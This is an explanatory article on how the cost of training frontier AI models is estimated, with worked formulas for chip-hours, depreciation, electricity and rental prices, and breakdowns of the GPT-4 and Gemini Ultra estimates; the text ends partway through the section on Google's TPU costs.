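# The cost of training frontier AI models, from GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra to the billion-dollar runs projected for 2027

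## What a training run is and what its price can mean

A training run is the computation that produces an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use large language models, which consist mostly of parameters, the billions or even trillions of numbers that determine what text the model produces in response to an input. Training sets those numbers. For frontier models, the ones trained with the most computing power at the time of their release, this takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Outside estimates of the price of one such run rose from tens of millions of dollars in 2023 to about half a billion in 2025, and forecasts for 2027 exceed a billion.

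Developers rarely disclose what they paid, so almost every public figure is an outsider's estimate. Estimates of the same run can differ several-fold. Some of that spread comes from uncertainty about how many chips ran and for how long. The rest comes from people using "cost" to mean different things, which better data would not fix.

### From raw text to a finished model

In pre-training, the first stage, the developer's software splits a huge collection of text (web pages, books, computer code) into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. The software measures how wrong the predictions were, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and moves on to the next batch. Leading models go through tens of trillions of tokens over periods that can exceed 100 days, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly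 statistical survey of the field from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

After pre-training, a model can continue text fluently but is a poor assistant. In post-training, the developer trains it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), then has it attempt tasks and strengthens whatever led to the attempts that scored well (reinforcement learning). The "final run" behind a released model includes both pre-training and post-training but excludes the experiments that came before.

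The division of computing between training phases varies a good deal. *EngGPT2* (2026), the technical report on a small European model, lists about 235,000 chip-hours for pre-training and only 4,000 for post-training. A chip-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), fine-tuning and reinforcement learning make up about a third of some 53,000 chip-hours, though the developers were continuing the pre-training of an existing model.

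EngGPT2's pre-training would have taken one chip almost 27 years. It took about 23 days on up to 512 chips, a tiny cluster by frontier standards. Each chip handles a share of every step and needs the others' results before it can go on, so a single fault can stop the whole run. *MoFa* (2025) recounts that Meta had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, or roughly one every three hours, when it pre-trained the largest version of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips. Developers regularly save a checkpoint, a complete copy of the state of training, so that they can restart from the latest one after a failure. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a run on 2,048 brand-new chips in which an alarm was set to go off whenever three minutes passed without a completed step. Faults can also delay the start of a run. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites a run on a 60-server cluster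 in which a data-loading fault stretched the start-up to more than eight hours.

All this waiting costs money, since a rented chip accrues charges and a purchased one loses value whether or not the model is training. It also makes published chip-hour counts harder to interpret, because readers have to check what the developers included. In the table for the Indian-language model, for example, one phase includes start-up and recovery time, while the table as a whole excludes retries and discarded runs.

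### The units of measurement

Researchers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in the run. Each operation is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. FLOP per second is a measure of speed. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform just under a thousand trillion FLOP per second in a number format common in training.

An H100 chip sold for about $34,000 at its release in 2022. *What you need to know about AI chips*, by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, compares the price of such a chip to that of a new car and its power draw to that of a running microwave oven. Renting costs less upfront. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume a price of $1.50 to $3 per hour for a closely related chip. A chip-hour is one chip used for one hour, so a thousand chips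 for one hour and one chip for a thousand hours both come to a thousand chip-hours.

No training run keeps its chips at full speed, because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a run achieves. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the institute fills gaps in its database, gives 30 to 50% as typical for large runs, so an hour of chip time yields 18 to 30 minutes' worth of full-speed arithmetic. Smaller teams often do worse. EngGPT2's training, for example, reached 21% utilisation in pre-training and only 8% in one later phase. Reinforcement learning also tends to have low utilisation, because much of that phase is spent generating answers, which uses the chips less efficiently.

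Outsiders often know, or can guess, the FLOP in a run but not the chip-hours, so their cost estimates depend on the utilisation they assume. If they assume 20% when it was 40%, their estimates of chip-hours and cost will be double the true figures.

Chips also differ in speed, so analysts convert counts of them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak speed by that of an H100, so Google's TPUv7, for instance, counts as about 2.3 H100s. The H100 became the standard unit because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The conversion relies on chips' specifications, and real performance can differ from them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that a developer with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of GPT-4-sized runs at the same time.

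### Four answers to "what did it cost?"

After a training run, the same chips can be used to train another model or for serving, which means running finished models for users. How much of the hardware's price to assign to the first model is therefore a choice, and *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) sets out the main options.

Cottier and colleagues prefer to measure amortised cost, which is the value the hardware loses during the run plus the cost of electricity. The hardware loses value mostly because newer chips do more work per dollar, rather than through wear. On the study's assumptions, a chip loses about 28% of its value in its first year. Amortised cost is the best starting point for judging whether a model earned back the resources that went into it, but the study's figures leave out the data-centre building, the people who maintain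 it and the price of acquiring training data.

Rental cost is simpler to calculate. It is the number of chip-hours multiplied by a cloud company's hourly price, which already covers power, networking and the company's margin. Developers who publish a cost often calculate it this way. The EngGPT2 team assumed two euros per chip-hour and arrived at €500,000 for the whole pipeline. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists 2.788 million chip-hours and $5.576 million for V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, or exactly two dollars per chip-hour.

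The rental figure is usually too high for a company that owns its chips or has a private deal with a cloud provider. Cottier and colleagues found that rental costs were, on average, about twice the amortised costs. They also asked several cloud companies for quotes and found that prices were negotiable, sometimes to far below the public list. A rental estimate for a Google model is therefore what an outside customer would have paid for the same chip time, and Google probably paid much less.

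Purchase cost is the full price of the chips, servers and network used for the run. It is ten to a hundred times higher than amortised cost (for GPT-4, $800 million against $40 million), because a run of a few months uses up only a small part of the hardware's life. EngGPT2 was trained on 512 Nvidia A100s, which sold for around $12,500 each in 2022. The chips alone would have cost $6.4 million, more than ten times the rental cost. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a policy paper on national AI capability, puts the cost of a 100,000-chip cluster at $3 billion to $5 billion.

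The purchase cost of a cluster is the right figure for the barrier to entry and for the money at risk if the models disappoint. It is not the cost of one model, since the cluster will train others. Renting lowers the barrier for a newcomer but doesn't remove it, because somebody still has to buy the cluster and will want a long commitment from whoever uses it.

The fourth answer is the cost of the whole development, including experiments, failed runs and staff, which is what a company has to budget for. Cottier and colleagues tried to estimate this for only four models, because they had to estimate the pay and working time of everyone on the contributor lists. Pay for researchers and engineers, including equity, made up 29 to 49% of the total. They also assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as the final run alone, with a best guess of about two.

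That multiplier now looks low when applied to company budgets. It rested largely on models from 2020 to 2022. Denain and Wu compared spending on final runs with total spending on research compute at OpenAI and two Chinese companies, and found that final runs made up less than a quarter of the total at each. The two results are not strictly comparable, because a company's research compute also includes basic research and work on models it never releases, and nobody can say how much of that belongs to each product. Still, a final-run figure leaves out most of what a frontier developer spends on making models.

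Denain and Wu observe that people who discuss the cost of training a frontier model often mean only the final run. If most of the spending goes on finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer from the leaders could repeat the result for a fraction of the original cost. The price of the final run would then be a fair first guess at what the competitor needs to spend, and a better one than the leader's whole budget.

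### Who publishes the figures and who uses them

Most public estimates trace back to Epoch AI, an organisation founded in 2021. It maintains a database of more than 3,200 AI models with their training compute, hardware and, where possible, cost. According to the *Epoch Database Guide*, each cost entry is the developer's own figure where one exists and an estimate otherwise, converted to 2020 dollars. The charts in Cottier and colleagues use 2023 dollars, so two Epoch figures for the same model may differ.

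Stanford's AI Index did much to spread estimates of training cost. Its 2024 edition included rental-cost estimates prepared with Epoch, which the press soon repeated. Campus Technology's *Industry Leading Academia in AI Research* (2024), for example, gave the Index's figures for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra alongside one of about $900 for the original 2017 Transformer, the design from which today's language models descend. The 2025 edition still had estimates for individual models, which Tom's Hardware's *AI costs drop 280-fold but harmful incidents rise 56 percent* repeated. The research chapter of the 2026 edition has no section on training cost, but it reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times needed to estimate it for several of their largest models.

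Our World in Data republishes Epoch's data for a general audience. Similar figures in all these places are not independent confirmations of one another. The underlying estimates are also rough. Cottier and colleagues consider their amortised costs accurate to within a factor of three or four for models trained on commercially sold chips, and to within a factor of five for those trained on Google's own chips.

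Executives occasionally give cost figures. In April 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that developers were likely to spend close to a billion dollars on a single training run that year. Cottier and colleagues took this to mean amortised cost. That interpretation is reasonable but uncertain, and it matters because purchase cost and amortised cost differ greatly. Stock-market filings are a newer and more reliable source. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research compute spending when they went public in January 2026. Such filings cover a company's total, however, so outsiders have to work out each model's share.

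Forecasters want these figures because money may limit how long training runs can keep growing. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), for instance, cites *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*. Governments have more immediate reasons. The 2024 AI Index named the rising cost of training as one reason universities and public bodies had fallen behind industry, and a ministry considering building a national model has to know which of the four costs it would take on. *Sovereign by necessity?* calls the training run "only the visible tip" of the expense.

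Regulators mostly count FLOP rather than dollars. The European Union's AI Act attaches duties to models above certain amounts of training compute, and Epoch AI projects that tens to hundreds of models will have crossed such thresholds by 2030. Lawmakers can use cost estimates to judge what sort of organisation can reach a given threshold, and sometimes a fairly small one can. The EngGPT2 team, whose training run cost half a million euros, concluded that its model already counts as general-purpose AI under the Act.

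## How outsiders turn chips and days into dollars

A simple example can illustrate the formulas that analysts apply to real models. Suppose a developer trains a model for 100 days on 10,000 new chips, which cost $40,000 each including servers and networking. The purchase cost is $400 million. Renting the same hardware for those 100 days at $2 per chip-hour would cost $48 million, and the amortised cost is about $35 million before electricity.

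### Counting chip-hours

Amortised and rental estimates both start from chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the length of the run in hours. For example, 10,000 chips running 24 hours a day for 100 days use 24 million chip-hours.

Developers often keep one or both of those numbers to themselves. Outsiders who have an estimate of the training compute can work backwards from it:

chip-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

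The part in brackets is the number of operations one chip performs in an hour. Training for BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, ran at 150 trillion FLOP per second on each Nvidia A100 chip. The chip's peak is 312 trillion, so utilisation was 48%.

If the invented run uses chips as fast as an H100, which peaks at 989 trillion FLOP per second, at 40% utilisation, its 24 million chip-hours amount to 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An outsider who knew only the FLOP and guessed 30% utilisation would get 32 million chip-hours, while a guess of 50% would give 19 million. Somebody who knew how many chips ran and for how many days would not need to guess utilisation, so a leaked chip count can be more useful to an analyst than a good estimate of FLOP. Cottier and colleagues treat their chip-hour figures as uncertain by a factor of three, a wider margin than they allow for the price of an Nvidia chip.

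### From one chip to a cluster

An AI chip sits in a server, typically with seven others, alongside ordinary processors, memory and the links between the chips. To find out how much the rest of the server adds to the price, Cottier and colleagues divided the price of Nvidia's eight-chip servers by the price of eight loose chips. The ratio was 1.54, 1.69 and 1.66 for three successive generations, and they use an average of 1.64 for chips without a known server price.

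The network that connects the servers is an additional cost. An estimate based on Nvidia's reference design for H100 clusters puts it at 19% of the cost of the whole cluster. The servers make up the other 81%, so the cost of the whole cluster is the cost of the servers divided by 0.81, or multiplied by about 1.23.

purchase cost per chip = chip price × 1.64 × 1.23

The two factors together double the price of the chip. The $40,000 in the invented case consists of about $19,800 for the chip, $12,700 for its share of the server and $7,500 for its share of the network.

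The server factor is less certain. A separate cost breakdown of an H100 server implies about 1.4, and Cottier and colleagues use a range of 1.3 to 2.1 in their uncertainty analysis. With the same $19,800 chip, that range would give an all-in price of $32,000 to $51,000. They consider their purchase costs accurate to within a factor of two for chips on open sale and about four for Google's chips, whose production cost they had to estimate.

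### How much value the run uses up

To calculate the amortised cost, Cottier and colleagues assume that hardware loses value at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. Its value is therefore divided by 10^0.14, or 1.38, each year, which leaves 72% after one year and 52% after two.

This rate comes from the yearly growth in the work that new chips do per dollar, not from second-hand prices. Breakdowns matter much less. BLOOM's cluster of 384 chips had one or two failures a week, and even if every failure had destroyed a chip, the average chip would have lasted 3.7 years. Nvidia also replaces defective chips under warranty.

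The calculation has two steps. The first sets the value of a chip on the day training starts:

start value = purchase cost per chip ÷ 10^(0.14 × years since the chip became available)

The count begins 90 days after release for Nvidia chips, to allow for delivery. The chips in the hypothetical example are new, so their starting value is the full $40,000.

The second step charges for the time used:

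amortised hardware cost = start value × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 × 2.303

A year has 8,760 hours, so 24 million chip-hours are about 2,740 chip-years. The yearly rate of loss when training begins is 0.14 × 2.303 (the natural logarithm of ten), or 0.322. Multiplying 2,740 × $40,000 × 0.322 gives $35.3 million.

This approximation applies the initial rate of loss to the whole run, although the daily dollar loss shrinks slightly as the value falls. The exact formula gives $33.8 million. Cottier and colleagues accept the difference because the exact formula requires the length of the run and the number of chips separately, and they could estimate chip-hours more often and more reliably than either.

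### Electricity

The formula for energy is a chain of multiplications:

energy cost = price per kilowatt-hour × rated power × share of rated power drawn × site overhead × chip-hours

Rated power here means the whole server's rated power divided by its number of chips. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.82 to cover the server's other equipment, so a 700-watt chip counts as 1.27 kilowatts. Servers seldom draw their full rating, and Cottier and colleagues settled on an average of 75% for Nvidia-type chips. In its cost model of a typical American AI data centre, Epoch AI multiplies power by 1.14 for site overhead, which covers cooling and power distribution, and prices electricity at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour.

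The invented run therefore uses about 26 million kilowatt-hours of electricity, which costs $2.2 million and brings the amortised cost to $37.5 million. Electricity is 6% of that total. Across the models in the study, electricity averaged 9% of the cost, the chips 44%, the rest of the server 29% and the network 17%. These shares are approximate because the network share is an assumption and the server share is based on the three price comparisons above.

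Doubling the electricity price would raise the cost of the hypothetical run by only 6%. Power can still delay a training run, because the developer has to find a site with enough of it.

### Renting the same hours

The rental method needs only one formula:

rental cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

The hard part is choosing the price. Cottier and colleagues matched each model with the cloud company its developer probably used (Microsoft for OpenAI, for example), then took the price from the date closest to when the developer probably obtained the hardware. They chose the list price for a three-year commitment, even for short runs, because the quotes they collected suggested it was closest to what developers pay.

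Prices for the same type of chip vary widely. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that surveys more than a hundred buyers and sellers of computing, puts the one-year contract price of an H100 at $1.70 per hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. List prices are far higher. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, found in October 2026 that the cloud company Lambda listed the chip at $3.99 and that Amazon charged $6.88 without a commitment. The invented run would cost $41 million at the lowest price and $165 million at the highest.

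Contract prices are a better guide than posted prices to the cost of a large run. SemiAnalysis explains that most rental business is done through privately negotiated contracts of six months or more, and that posted prices often change only after contract prices do. AI developers dominate the longest contracts, which run four to five years, and a single deal can cover tens of thousands of chips.

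Putting the formula for chip-hours into the rental formula gives an equation that leads straight from FLOP to dollars, which Denain and Wu used for the models of two Chinese companies:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

With 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 40% utilisation and $2 an hour, this equation gives the same $48 million. It is useful because FLOP estimates exist for many models whose hardware is unknown, but utilisation and price are both guesses. Denain and Wu assumed 15 to 35% utilisation for pre-training and a price of $1.50 to $3. The low utilisation reflects the H800, a version of the H100 with slower memory and links. The invented run would cost $41 million at 35% utilisation and $1.50 an hour, and $192 million at 15% and $3. Both guesses are unlikely to be so far off in the same direction, so Denain and Wu sampled 50,000 random combinations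 and reported the range that most results fell into.

The cost of reinforcement learning has to be calculated separately because its utilisation is so low. Suppose the developer adds a phase with a tenth as many FLOP as the original run, at 10% utilisation instead of 40%. Each operation takes four times as much chip time, so the bill rises by 40% for 10% more computing. Nobody outside the companies knows the actual utilisation for this phase, and Denain and Wu give 5 to 20% in their main text but 1 to 10% in their appendix.

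The peak speed also depends on the number format. Denain and Wu used a peak about 1.5 times as high for the one model whose developer reported training with 8-bit numbers. The higher peak cuts that model's estimated cost by a third if utilisation is the same.

### Which assumptions matter most

The table changes one assumption at a time in the invented case. The amortised figures include electricity.

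| Assumption changed | Amortised cost ($ million) | Rental cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5 | 48 |
| Utilisation 30%, same FLOP | 50 | 64 |
| Utilisation 50%, same FLOP | 30 | 38 |
| Rental price $1.50 | 37.5 | 36 |
| Rental price $3 | 37.5 | 72 |
| Value loss of 0.10 orders of magnitude a year | 27 | 48 |
| Value loss of 0.18 orders of magnitude a year | 48 | 48 |
| Chips already a year old at the start | 28 | 48 |

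Cottier and colleagues ran similar tests on their real models and found that depreciation had less effect. Lowering the rate to 0.10 reduced their estimates by 15% on average, and raising it to 0.18 increased them by 10%. Even 0.30, an extreme value based on a claim that chips had become a thousand times faster at running models in a decade, increased them by only 30%.

This is because most models in the study's data were trained on chips that had been on the market for a while. A higher depreciation rate makes such chips lose value faster during the run, but it also means they had less value left at the start, and the two effects partly cancel. The hypothetical chips are brand new, so nothing offsets the faster loss. The study's averages therefore understate the effect of a higher rate for a developer that trains on each new generation of chips as soon as it is released.

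The assumed dates had little effect on the cost estimates. Changing the delay before delivery and the start of training by up to three months shifted average costs by between −4% and +10%.

### Depreciation in the study and in company accounts

Companies that own AI chips must estimate the same loss of value in their accounts, and most assume it happens more slowly. Mint's *Big Tech accounting creates a blind spot in the AI boom* reports that the large technology companies depreciate such equipment over five or six years. At the start of 2025, Meta lengthened the assumed life of some servers and network equipment to 5.5 years, which it expected to cut that year's depreciation by about $2.9 billion. Amazon instead shortened the assumed life of some servers from six years to five, saying that AI was speeding up the development of technology.

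Accountants usually spread the cost of hardware evenly over its useful life. On Meta's 5.5-year schedule, the 100 days of the invented run would use up $20 million of the hardware's value, compared with $35 million by the method of Cottier and colleagues. Their rate for new chips is close to that of an even three-year write-down, which would give $36.5 million. But three years after purchase, when the even write-down would reach zero, their formula still leaves 38% of the value. After about four years, it leaves the same share as Meta's schedule.

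Some analysts consider a three-year chip life realistic. Fortune (2026) describes a calculation in which an H100 earns a profit of $36,000 in its second year and loses more than $4,400 in its fourth. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* similarly argues that even a working three-year-old chip becomes obsolete once competitors run models on chips four to five times as fast.

Chips have, if anything, improved faster than Cottier and colleagues assumed. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar grew by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, or 0.17 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, the hardware part of the hypothetical run would cost $44 million instead of $35 million. But performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024 and roughly doubled each year after that, so a constant yearly rate can be well off for any particular 100 days.

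Yet the market price of old chips has not followed. According to SemiAnalysis, some customers renewed H100 contracts in early 2026 at the rate they had agreed two or three years before, and some signed on until 2028. In October 2026 Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cited figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that showed H100 rents had risen 35% since January. Every chip the firm tracked rented for 9 to 143% more than it would have if its rent had declined evenly over six years.

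These prices count against the three-year view for now. The argument from progress depends on anyone who wants the better chip being able to buy it, and in 2026 buyers could not get enough of them. If the shortage ends, old chips may lose value quickly.

If the shortage means that chips barely lose value over a 100-day training run, the amortised cost falls towards the electricity bill, even though the developer has given up 24 million chip-hours that somebody else would have paid for. The rental price is then the better measure of what the run cost the developer.

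### Why rental estimates came out twice as high

Estimates based on rental prices are, on average, twice those based on amortised cost. The gap is smaller in the hypothetical example, $48 million against $37.5 million, because $2 an hour is a low rental price. The amortised cost is $1.56 per chip-hour, so the rental price would have to be a little over $3 for the first estimate to be double the second.

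In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, a summary of their study, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) write that the gap exists because many frontier developers train on their own hardware, while cloud companies set their prices for outside customers. Those prices have to cover the building, the staff, the interest on the investment and the hours when nobody rents the chips, and still leave a profit.

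The age of the chips probably contributes too. Under the amortised method, a two-year-old chip has lost almost half its value, but Cottier and colleagues note that the rental prices in their data were sparse and stable over time. If the invented cluster were two years old and still rented for $2, its amortised cost would be $21 million and its rental cost would be 2.3 times that.

The amortised figure is sometimes too low, because the formula depreciates a chip from the time its type became available, even if the developer bought it later. Epoch AI puts the price of a new H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, a fall of 13%. The formula would take off 48% over two years, so it greatly understates what a developer paid for H100s in 2025.

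Cottier and colleagues nevertheless recommend using amortised cost for frontier models wherever the data allow. It reflects the lower costs that large developers actually face, and it can be split into chips, servers, network and energy. Both methods show costs growing at nearly the same rate, about 2.4-fold a year, so the choice of method mainly affects estimates for individual models.

The estimates could be compared with reported costs for only two models, both tiny by current standards. For OPT-175B, a 2022 model, Meta recorded 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour for the cluster, or $1.98 million. The rental estimate was $1.5 million and the amortised estimate $0.7 million. An hourly rate for a cluster is a kind of rental price, so this comparison was bound to favour the rental method. BLOOM cost about $3 million including experiments. If the final run's share of the money matched its 37% share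 of the energy, it cost around $1.2 million. The rental estimate was $2 million and the amortised estimate $0.8 to $0.9 million.

### Buildings, interest and data

The amortised formula leaves out the data-centre building, its upkeep and the interest on money borrowed to buy the hardware. Epoch AI's cost model of a one-gigawatt data centre includes all three. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that such a site costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate, and that servers account for 60% of the total cost of owning it.

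The same proportions can be applied to the invented cluster, whose servers cost about $325 million without the network. In Epoch AI's model, a year's use of the servers costs 24% of their purchase price, which covers both the loss of value and the cost of capital. At that rate, 100 days cost about $21 million, and if servers are 60% of the total, the whole bill is about $36 million.

This is almost exactly the $37.5 million from the method of Cottier and colleagues, which counts fewer costs but depreciates the hardware faster. The agreement is partly luck. In Epoch AI's model, the site costs $13 billion a year if the computing equipment lasts three years, and the hypothetical run would cost about $54 million. If the equipment lasts seven years, the site costs $7 billion a year and the run would cost about $29 million. The equipment's lifespan therefore affects the estimate more than leaving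 out the building does.

Both calculations omit the cost of training data. Analysts cannot estimate it by applying another multiplier to chip-hours, because what a developer pays publishers or expert annotators does not depend on how long the chips run.

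## GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Llama 3.1: what each estimate rests on

People often quote training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023), $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra (December 2023) and $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024). All three figures are rental costs from Stanford's AI Index, but the quality of their inputs varies widely. Meta published its chip-hours, the numbers for OpenAI come from a leak, and outsiders had to infer Google's.

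The first two figures appear in a chart in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024):

| Model | Year | Estimated rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | $930 |
| BERT-Large | 2018 | $3,288 |
| RoBERTa Large | 2019 | $160,018 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | $4,324,883 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 2021 | $6,405,653 |
| LaMDA | 2022 | $1,319,586 |
| PaLM | 2022 | $12,389,056 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | $78,352,034 |
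| Llama 2 70B | 2023 | $3,931,897 |
| Gemini Ultra | 2023 | $191,400,000 |

The method is not precise enough to justify so many digits, and the GPT-4 figure could fairly be written as "about $80 million." Of 138 models large enough to qualify, only 48 had enough public information for an estimate. Where the researchers found no three-year rental price for a chip, they calculated one from the cloud company's average discount or used the price of a closely related chip. They then adjusted the results for inflation.

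### GPT-4: one leak behind the estimates

OpenAI has disclosed very little about how it trained GPT-4. Its technical report gives August 2022 as the end of training and lists 284 contributors. OpenAI has not released the model's size, and reports of it range from 1 trillion to 1.8 trillion parameters (Meyer, 2024, *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*).

The usual figures for GPT-4's chips, training days and utilisation come from a single SemiAnalysis article, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023), published in July 2023 and based on what Patel and Wong called "many sources". The details were behind a paywall, but The Decoder and other technology publications soon reported them. According to Patel and Wong, OpenAI used about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days at 32 to 36% utilisation, for a total of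 about 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The FLOP figure can be checked against the leaked design. GPT-4 is reportedly a mixture of experts, a type of model in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. Patel and Wong give a total of 1.8 trillion parameters, of which about 280 billion are active for any one token. They put the training data at 13 trillion tokens, counting repeats, since OpenAI went through its text twice and its computer code four times. A standard rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token:

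6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion = 2.18 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Somebody who used all 1.8 trillion parameters by mistake would get more than six times as much.

The hardware figures are also consistent. Running 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days takes 54 to 60 million chip-hours. An A100 peaks at 312 trillion FLOP per second, so 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 32 to 36% utilisation takes 53 to 60 million chip-hours. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone who had the FLOP, the chips and the days could have calculated the utilisation from them. It rules out a careless error in the leak, but the sources could still have been wrong.

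Patel and Wong give three reasons for the low utilisation. Frequent failures forced OpenAI to restart repeatedly from checkpoints. OpenAI had also split the model into 15 successive stages on different chips, and chips in later stages sit idle until the earlier ones pass on their results. Patel and Wong also suspected that the "cluster" was several smaller ones with slow links between them.

A year later, SemiAnalysis lowered its chip count. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) repeats the FLOP count and the 90 to 100 days but gives about 20,000 A100s. It doesn't explain the change, which is unlikely to be a slip because the peak speed it gives for the whole cluster also matches 20,000 chips. With a fifth fewer chips, utilisation would have to be 40 to 44% to complete the same computation in the same time.

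No better source has replaced the leak. In December 2025, Epoch AI's *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) still used the leaked figure of 90 to 100 days for GPT-4's training run. The GPT-4 estimates that follow therefore share most of their inputs, and if the leak was wrong, all of them are wrong.

### How one run costs $40 million, $78 million and $800 million

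The middle of the reported range, 25,000 chips for 95 days, is 57 million chip-hours, from which one can roughly reproduce the published estimates.

Patel and Wong assumed a cloud price of about $1 per A100-hour and arrived at $63 million. That is slightly more than even 100 days would cost at exactly $1, so they must have rounded one of their numbers. They warned that the true cost was much higher, because their figure leaves out experiments, failed runs, data collection, staff and the training on human feedback that followed pre-training. They also assumed that the hardware could be rented from someone else who had bought it.

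The $78 million estimate in the AI Index implies a price of about $1.37 per chip-hour. Most of the gap between the two rental estimates therefore comes from different hourly prices for an A100, and little of it from the size of the run.

To estimate the purchase cost of GPT-4's training hardware, Cottier and colleagues used a 2020 price of $15,000 per A100 and multiplied it by 1.66 to cover the rest of the server. Adding the network brings the cost to about $30,600 per chip, or $765 million for 25,000 chips. Their published estimate is $800 million. OpenAI probably didn't pay that amount itself, since it trained the model on its partner Microsoft's cloud.

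The amortised cost starts from the same $765 million. According to the study, the A100 became available in August 2020 and training began around May 2022, so the hardware had been losing value for about 21 months. At a depreciation rate of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, it was worth $435 million when training began. The run used a little over 8% of that value, or $36.5 million. Electricity adds about $3 million, for a total of $39 million, compared with the $40 million that Cottier and colleagues published.

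The run's short length therefore explains only part of the twentyfold gap between purchase cost and amortised cost. The chips had also lost over 40% of their value, at least on paper, before the run began.

As with the H100, market prices suggest a much smaller loss of value. In Cottier and colleagues' price data, an A100 sold for $12,500 in 2022, 17% less than in 2020. If Microsoft bought many of the chips shortly before the run, a fairer starting value would be about $25,500 per chip, including server and network. That would raise the amortised cost to $56 million, close to the lower rental estimate.

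The number of chips matters about as much:

| GPT-4, 95 days | 25,000 chips | 20,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 57 million | 46 million |
| Amortised cost | $39 million | $31 million |
| Rental cost at $1.37 | $78 million | $63 million |
| Rental cost at $1 | $57 million | $46 million |
| Purchase cost | $765 million | $612 million |

### What "more than" $100 million could include

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is the only insider who has publicly given a figure for GPT-4's cost. He put it at "more than" $100 million, which Meyer rightly calls vague. Altman gave no upper limit and didn't say what the amount covered.

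The figure could cover the final training run alone if OpenAI paid a high price for compute. For 57 million chip-hours, that price would be more than $1.75 per A100-hour. This is well above the $1.37 in the AI Index but not unreasonable for a public list price. A large customer with a private deal is unlikely to have paid that much.

Altman may instead have meant the whole development of the model. Cottier and colleagues estimated the amortised hardware cost of developing GPT-4 at $90 million, multiplying the final run's computing by 2.2 to cover the rest of the work. They then added staff costs. For most models, they assumed that each listed contributor spent a median of 20% of their working time on the project, and that a full-time researcher or engineer cost a median of $330,000 a year, including equity.

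Hardware made up 47 to 64% of the total development cost of the four models examined in this way. If GPT-4 falls within that range, it cost $140 million to $190 million to develop. That fits Altman's remark, and development cost seems the more natural meaning when a chief executive is asked what a model cost. But his remark set no upper limit, so it would fit $500 million equally well. It can't be used to choose between $40 million and $78 million for the final run, since both could be correct.

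The AI Index's $78 million estimate covers renting the chips for the final run, and nothing suggests that Altman's $100 million referred to the same thing. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't show that the AI Index was about a quarter too low, though writers sometimes conclude this.

### Gemini Ultra: pricing a chip that Google doesn't sell

Google trained Gemini Ultra on its own fourth-generation tensor processing units (TPU v4), but did not publish the number of chips, their utilisation or the size of the model. Outsiders therefore have to base a cost estimate on an estimate of the total FLOP used in training. Stanford HAI's AI Index 2024 gives 50 billion petaFLOP (5 × 10²⁵ FLOP).

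That number is itself uncertain. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* explains how Epoch AI estimates training compute when a developer keeps it secret. The researchers calculate it from the hardware and how long it ran, or count operations from the model's design and data. If they can do neither, they compare the model's test scores with those of models whose compute is known. The first two methods are largely unavailable for Gemini Ultra. Patel and Nishball agree that it took at least as much computing as GPT-4, which is consistent with 5 × 10²⁵ but doesn't establish that figure.

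A TPU v4 has a peak speed of about 277 trillion FLOP per second, 28% of an H100's. At 40% utilisation, an assumed value in the middle of the usual range, the run would take 125 million chip-hours. The 2025 AI Index puts training at around 100 days, so Google would have needed about 52,000 chips. The run would take 167 million chip-hours and 70,000 chips at 30% utilisation, or 100 million chip-hours and 42,000 chips at 50%.

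Google rents TPUs to customers, so a rental estimate is possible. The AI Index's estimate of $191 million works out at $1.53 per chip-hour if utilisation was 40%, $1.15 if it was 30%, and $1.91 if it was 50%.

The amortised method needs a purchase price, and a TPU has none. Cottier and colleagues estimated what one costs Google in two ways.

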